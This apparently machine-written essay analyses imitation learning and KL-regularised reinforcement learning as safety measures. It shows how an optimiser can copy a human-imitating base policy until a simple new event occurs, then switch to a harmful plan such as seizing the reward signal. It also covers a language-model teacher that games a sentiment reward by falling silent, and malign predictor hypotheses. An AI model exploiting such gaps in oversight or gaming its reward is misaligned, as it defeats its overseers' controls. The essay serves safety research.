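Supervised learning usually assumes that test cases come from the same distribution as training cases. An imitator violates this assumption once it starts acting, because its own actions determine which situations it meets next. *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2010) showed that its errors can then compound, with a regret bound that grows with the square of the task's length.

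Rajaraman, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning*, give an informal derivation. Suppose that the operator is deterministic and that the imitator, while it is still on the operator's path, picks a wrong act with probability ε at each step. After one wrong act it is lost for the rest of the run, which has H steps. The chance that the first mistake comes at step t is ε(1 − ε)^(t−1), and that mistake spoils H − t + 1 steps. Adding up over all t gives

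expected number of spoiled steps ≤ min(H, εH²).

If ε is one in a million and the controller acts once a second, it spoils an average of 6.5 steps in an hour of 3,600 steps. In a day it spoils an average of 3,627, or about an hour's worth. Running the controller 24 times as long therefore makes the loss 560 times as large. If the operator corrected each mistake at once, the averages would be 0.0036 steps an hour and 0.086 a day.

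The bound on expected total error doesn't limit what the imitator does after its first mistake, because a deterministic operator never produces a history that contains that mistake.

But the bound does limit the chance of leaving the operator's path at all, and that removes part of the problem. If D is the total divergence over one run, the imitator leaves the path with probability at most D. If leaving it costs at most R, the expected loss is at most R·D, however many steps remain. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, prove a bound of this kind for behaviour cloning, which means training a system simply to predict the expert's acts. With log loss, n demonstrations and a finite list of policies that includes the expert's, the expected loss is at most about

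R · ln(number of policies) / n.

In a task where every step counts equally, R equals H, so the loss grows linearly with H rather than quadratically. The quadratic growth came from holding ε fixed as the run got longer. If the operator follows the same rule at every step, a longer demonstration also contains more evidence about that rule, so ε falls.

If the rule can change at every step, longer runs bring no such benefit. Rajaraman and colleagues prove that any learner then loses at least about |S|H²/N steps on some tasks, where |S| is the number of possible situations, H the number of steps in a run and N the number of demonstrations. Suppose there are ten situations, two possible acts and hour-long runs at one step a second. Ignoring constants, reducing the expected loss to one step takes about 130 million demonstrated hours if the rule can change at every step, and about 25,000 if it can't.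 Foster and colleagues show that the quadratic growth remains in general for noisy experts, even with a fixed rule.

Experiments on a simulated walking robot and an Atari game tested the result by varying the length of the runs. The imitator's regret, scaled so that length alone wouldn't raise it, did not increase with length. Simplified experiments on generating text showed largely the same pattern, though it was less clear-cut. All of these experiments measured average performance, and none tested an imitator on a situation that the demonstrations left out.

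The usual remedy is to let the imitator act and have the expert mark what they would have done in each situation it reaches. This supplies the data that taking over had cut off. The best-known bound for this method, from Foster and colleagues, replaces R with H times the largest loss one wrong act can cause if the expert acts correctly from then on. That largest loss is essentially Christiano's ρ from the low-stakes setting. The remedy works well for a car that drifts a little towards the kerb. At 95 bar, one wrong act destroys the whole plant, and the expert's correction comes too late. Rajaraman and colleagues add that in the worst case, even being able to question the expert during the run doesn't improve on the quadratic bound.

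### Learning from one's own acts

Suppose the plant survives the imitator's mistake at step T, and nobody records what the operator would have done. If the imitator treats its own act as the operator's, Bayes' rule eliminates the true hypothesis, which gave that act a probability of zero. If it ignores its own acts, the rival hypothesis keeps its weight and can cause the same mistake again.

Ignoring its own acts doesn't clearly make an imitator safer. Suppose the rival has 1% of the weight and the plant will meet 100 strange readings. An imitator that counts its own acts as data commits itself at the first reading. It has a 99% chance of acting correctly there, which removes the rival for good, so its chance of making any mistake is 1%. An imitator that ignores its own acts draws afresh at each reading, so it has a 63% chance of making at least one mistake. Its total divergence is 1 nat,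 compared with 0.01 nats for the first imitator. The earlier limits on the chance of a disaster assume that the imitator counts its acts as data, so they don't apply to one that ignores them.

Counting them causes a different error. Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021) point out in *Shaking the foundations* that a sequence model can treat its own output as evidence about the world. A model that happens to write that cheeseburgers are on the menu may then continue as if they were. Suppose operators in the plant vent the line when they smell gas, and no gauge records the smell. An imitator that vents the line by chance would then treat the venting as evidence of gas, and might go on to evacuate the building. Ortega and colleagues propose treating the model's acts as interventions, which carry no information about hidden causes.

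*Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (2024) argues that further training on the model's own runs can often remove such delusions, along with the model's wrong expectations about its own future actions. This seems right for the gas, since the new data would show that gas is no more common after the model vents the line. But the training would not rule out the rival that is wrong only at 95 bar unless a run reached 95 bar and somebody supplied the right response.

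### Predictions that change what they predict

A commenter on Xu's essay about the malign universal prior argued that malign hypotheses are dangerous only if predictions influence the data. In the limit of enough data, Solomonoff induction predicts as well as the best program in every computable world. Agents inside a hypothesis therefore lose all their influence in the long run, because using it would make their hypothesis predict worse than the best program.

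The guarantee covers only computable worlds, and the universal predictor isn't computable. A world that responds to the predictor's output in effect contains the predictor, so the guarantee doesn't apply. Someone could even run a copy of the predictor and always bring about the opposite of what it predicts. The commenter concluded that malignity depends as much on the environment as on the prior, and expected the problem to disappear once there is a good theory of predictors that are part of the world they predict.

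A single wrong forecast can cause a disaster even when total prediction loss is bounded. Suppose a river authority lowers its reservoir whenever the predictor gives a storm a probability above 1%. The rain doesn't depend on the reservoir, so the forecasts don't affect the data, and we can assume that some program generates the rainfall. The predictor is a weighted mixture of programs. One night there is a storm that the true program predicted with certainty, but a rival program with 1,000 times its weight gave probability zero. The mixture therefore gave the storm a probability of 1/1001, which is below the threshold, so the reservoir stays full and the dam overflows. The total regret is only about ten bits, the predictor is perfect from then on, and the guarantee that its predictions converge to the true probabilities still holds.

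For the harm to occur, somebody must use the prediction, but the prediction need not influence the data. By this argument, the agents' influence eventually ends, but that offers little protection if they need it only once. The commenter acknowledged that nobody can know how much data is enough.

Another participant replied that malign agents could restrict themselves to important decisions on which nobody can supply the right answer. This participant agreed that the malign prior wouldn't matter if people could correct every important decision and had time to recover from a catastrophe. The commenter answered that catastrophes are irrelevant, because developers could supply the right answers in training, before asking the system for any output. They would only have to know the right decision in every class of cases that an agent could recognise. The other participant replied that developers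 must also find the relevant inputs. For example, every engineer at the plant may know what to do at 95 bar, but that won't help if nobody thinks to include that pressure in the training data.

*Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* gives some support to the hope for a better theory. Solomonoff induction doesn't assume that a machine inside the world is computing it, so it assigns a low prior probability to its data coming from a robot's sensors and not from, say, a random dust cloud. This favours the malign hypotheses that need shorter bridge rules, and Wyeth thinks the low probability is a mistake. A predictor that assumed it was running on a machine in the world would give those hypotheses less weight. This change wouldn't affect the shortcut that leaves out the shutdown, because that shortcut doesn't benefit from the low probability.

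When predictions influence the data, a prediction that would otherwise have been false can come true and add little loss. Suppose a bank has a one-in-a-thousand chance of failing this week if nobody publishes a forecast, and one hypothesis gives failure a probability of 90%. If the bank survives, that hypothesis loses 3.3 bits. But if depositors read the forecast, panic and empty their accounts, the bank fails and the hypothesis loses only 0.15 bits. A hypothesis that gave the one-in-a-thousand chance, without including the forecast's effect on depositors, loses ten bits. The weight of the 90% hypothesis relative to this one rises by a factor of 900, and it can have the same effect next week. The bound on total loss limits confident errors when predictions don't influence the data, but it doesn't limit repeated forecasts that cause the failures they predict.

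### Searching for what the imitator cannot rule out

The worst kind of use is when another system searches for high-scoring acts that the predictor fails to exclude. Reinforcement learning trains a system by trial and error to earn a high reward, but the reward seldom captures everything its designers want. A common safeguard is to keep the trained system close to a "base policy" that imitates people, either by penalising the KL divergence from the trained system to the base policy or by keeping it below a limit. In *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) described this as the standard method for leading language models at the time, and argued that it becomes unreliable when the base policy is a Bayesian imitator.

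The theorem on total error limits the divergence from the operator to the imitator, and the safeguard limits the divergence from the optimiser to the imitator. Because divergence depends on the order of the distributions, the two limits together do not bound the divergence from the optimiser to the operator. Suppose the operator never opens the valve onto the walkway, and the imitator and the optimiser each open it 1% of the time. Both limits hold easily, but the divergence from the optimiser to the operator is infinite.

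Now let the imitator give the valve a probability of 2^(−20), about one in a million, because it can't quite rule the act out. An optimiser that opens the valve for certain has a divergence of log₂(1 / 2^(−20)) = 20 bits at that step, and this is the most that the act can cost. A smaller chance of opening it is far cheaper:

| Optimiser's probability of opening the valve | Increase over the imitator's probability | Cost (bits) |
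|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,048,576 times | 20 |
| 0.5 | 524,288 times | 9.0 |
| 0.1 | 104,858 times | 1.5 |
| 0.01 | 10,486 times | 0.12 |

This error is negligible for an imitator that only observes, and a total loss bound of 1,000 bits allows it on hundreds of millions of steps, but the optimiser needs only one of them.

A plan with many steps can add about as little prediction loss as a single act. Suppose one hypothesis with a weight of 2^(−20) predicts a whole plan of 100 harmful acts. The first act adds up to 20 bits of loss and rules out the other hypotheses. The imitator then gives the remaining 99 acts probabilities close to 1, so they add almost no loss. If the imitator instead gave each act a probability of 2^(−20) independently of the others, all 100 would add 2,000 bits.

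### Why a simple new event is enough

The main theorem of Cohen and colleagues shows that the universal prior always contains hypotheses of this kind. It uses these quantities:

- U is the utility function that the optimiser maximises, such as the sum of its rewards.
- E is an event that has never happened before and happens now, such as a pressure above 95 bar.
- v is any target below the highest expected utility that the optimiser could reach.
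- x is the history so far, and ξ(x) the mixture's probability for it.

For every choice of these, some policy achieves more than v while its total divergence from the imitator, over the whole rest of the run, is at most

Δ = K(U) + K(E) + K(v·ξ(x)) + d bits.

The constant d covers a few lines of code, including a search through possible plans. (The printed theorem divides Δ by log 2, which makes it looser than what the proof establishes.)

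To prove this, take any hypothesis on the list and write a second program that behaves exactly like it until E happens, then searches for a plan worth more than v and follows it. The second program needs the code for U to score plans, the code for E to detect when to switch, and the number v·ξ(x) to determine when the search stops. These additions make it at most Δ bits longer than the original, so it has at least 2^(−Δ) times the original's weight.

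Until E happens, the two programs make identical predictions, and no amount of data can change the ratio of their weights. This holds for every hypothesis on the list. When E finally happens, at least 2^(−Δ) of the total weight therefore belongs to programs that now follow the plan, and

ξ(acts) ≥ 2^(−Δ) · plan(acts)

for every sequence of acts. Taking logarithms gives the theorem. The bound on total error came from the same inequality, with the truth where the plan is now. A mixture can't predict badly for long relative to any hypothesis on its list, and the list includes harmful ones.

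Suppose that Δ is 200 bits. Averaged over a billion steps, that is 0.0000002 bits per step, so a limit on the average divergence would have to be extremely strict to exclude the plan. The optimiser can also imitate the operator with no divergence until a simple new event occurs, and then use all the divergence the limit allows.

More demonstrations barely help, because the length of the training record doesn't appear in Δ. A longer record only makes it slightly harder to find a simple event that hasn't happened yet. For example, "the step number is one billion" is a new event when it happens, but a very short program can describe it. Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest event still to come grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity.

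The theorem shows that a high-scoring policy exists within the limit. It implies danger only if, as Cohen and colleagues explicitly assume, the highest rewards require something unsafe, such as taking control of the reward signal, and the optimiser is capable enough to discover this. Their argument also depends on the universal prior, in which simple behaviour always keeps some weight. A smaller set of hypotheses might exclude the harmful plan, but its designers would have to show that it did.

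Limiting total variation distance (the largest difference in the probability that two policies give any event) instead of KL divergence would make things worse. The optimiser would then raise the probability only of acts that are best under its flawed reward, even if the base policy copied the operator perfectly. A limit on KL divergence at least keeps an act at probability zero if the base policy never takes it.

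### A teacher who stops talking

Cohen and colleagues looked for the same effect in a language model. Their base policy was the base version of Mixtral-8x7B, a model trained only to predict text. The optimiser started from this model and played a teacher in a written conversation, while the unmodified model played the student. A second program rated how positive each of the student's replies sounded, from 0 to 1, and this rating was the teacher's reward. Each conversation lasted 256 tokens (words or pieces of words).

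The usual method, a fixed penalty per token, didn't work well. Once the teacher found a rewarding strategy, the penalty was too small to matter. A larger penalty kept the teacher from learning anything. The researchers instead built a network that could not exceed a set total divergence per conversation, and trained three teachers with a budget of 20 nats and four with a budget of 10. They discarded one of the four because it earned much less reward than the others.

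The teachers learned to send empty messages, which tended to produce empty replies from the student, and the rating program scored these as neutral, at 0.5. With a budget of 20 nats, the teacher used much of it on the first few silences. After that the base model predicted silence, so further ones used little of the budget. The teacher also used some of it to switch once from double to single line spacing, which left room for more replies and so for more reward. With 10 nats, the budget was too small for the change of spacing, and the teacher kept the conversation silent only part of the time.

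GPT-3.5-turbo then compared pairs of transcripts. It chose the base model's teacher over the teacher trained with a 20-nat budget in 88.7% of pairs, and over the one trained with a 10-nat budget in 84.7%. It chose the 10-nat teacher over the 20-nat teacher in 82.3%.

When Cohen and colleagues doubled the conversations' length but kept the total budget the same, the average divergence per token fell by half. Silences were about as frequent as before when the budget was 10 nats and more frequent when it was 20. Under a limit on the average per token, the longer conversations would have seemed closer to the base model.

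They also estimated how far the teacher had moved from the people whose writing the model had learned from. A budget of 10 nats lets an optimiser settle on behaviour that the base policy shows about once in 22,000 conversations. They doubt that even one real conversation in 22,000 has a teacher who repeatedly answers a student's remarks with silence. If they are right, the teacher moved more than 10 nats from the people while staying within 10 nats of the model. The frequency is a guess, because nobody counted such conversations in the training data.

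The experiment supports the claim that an optimiser can incur a one-time penalty to switch an imitator into a simple, unhumanlike pattern. It doesn't show that high reward makes a pattern simple, which the theorem requires, because silence would be simple whatever the reward. Mixtral also isn't an explicit Bayesian mixture, and a silent teacher isn't a catastrophe. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge these limitations and regard current systems as too weak to show the full effect. In the forum discussion of *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, a reader compares the result with adversarial images, which are made by searching for tiny changes that cause a classifier to fail. The comparison seems apt and suggests that the problem doesn't depend on the details of Solomonoff's prior.

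### A pessimistic base policy and its price

The remedy that Cohen and colleagues propose is to replace the mixture with the imitator that Cohen, Hutter and Nanda designed, which gives each act the lowest probability that any model in its top set gives it. While the true model stays in that set, an act costs the optimiser at least as much as it would with the real operator as the base policy:

divergence from the pessimistic imitator ≥ divergence from the operator.

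Any policy within the limit is therefore within the same limit of the operator. The penalty for opening the valve onto the walkway rises from 20 bits to infinity. The principle changes from "don't do anything I wouldn't do" to "don't do anything I mightn't do".

This protection is complete only for acts that the operator would never perform. If the operator opens the valve once in a million times, the optimiser can still open it for a penalty of about 20 bits, even if its base policy is a perfect copy of the operator's. The table above then applies unchanged, and a 1% chance of disaster still adds only a small penalty.

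Ordinary acts become more expensive too. In the earlier example of a noisy operator, the true probabilities of shutting the line down and letting it run were 0.9 and 0.1, and the pessimistic imitator used 0.2 and 0.1. An optimiser that behaved exactly like the operator would pay

0.9 × log₂(0.9 / 0.2) + 0.1 × log₂(0.1 / 0.1) = 1.95 bits

at every such step, and would use up a budget of 20 bits after ten of them. To avoid this, it has to be able to decline to act. If it uses the probabilities 0.2 and 0.1 itself and leaves the decision to the operator the remaining 70% of the time, it pays nothing, but somebody has to be there to answer.

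Nobody knows how to compute a good approximation of the pessimistic imitator, so Cohen and colleagues could not test it. Training several networks and using the lowest probability any of them assigns may be a step towards one. Cohen and colleagues are reluctant to recommend this method where a catastrophe is possible, unless there is a strong argument that the networks cover every relevant hypothesis.

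The method may also rule out much of what people want from an optimiser. In the forum discussion, one reader objects that it works only until someone wants a system to do what they couldn't do themselves. Another answers that if past rewards are a reliable guide in a new situation, past behaviour probably is too. The first reader replies that rewards generalise further, because a person can recognise a cure for malaria without recognising any of the steps that led to it. Cohen and colleagues accept part of the objection, and claim only that the method could allow performance somewhat above human level without catastrophe.

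In *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, Ebtekar and Cohen (2026) try to make the optimiser itself cautious. The true rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the agent also considers it possible to receive a very large negative reward, −L. Once it is used to high rewards, it becomes reluctant to try new schemes. Suppose it gives a new scheme a one-in-a-million chance of leading to −L, and L is 10 million. The expected loss is 10, which outweighs any gain the scheme could bring over the next ten steps. So a small probability, which an ordinary optimiser would exploit, gives this agent a reason to avoid the scheme. Presumably the same reasoning would also put it off harmless new schemes.
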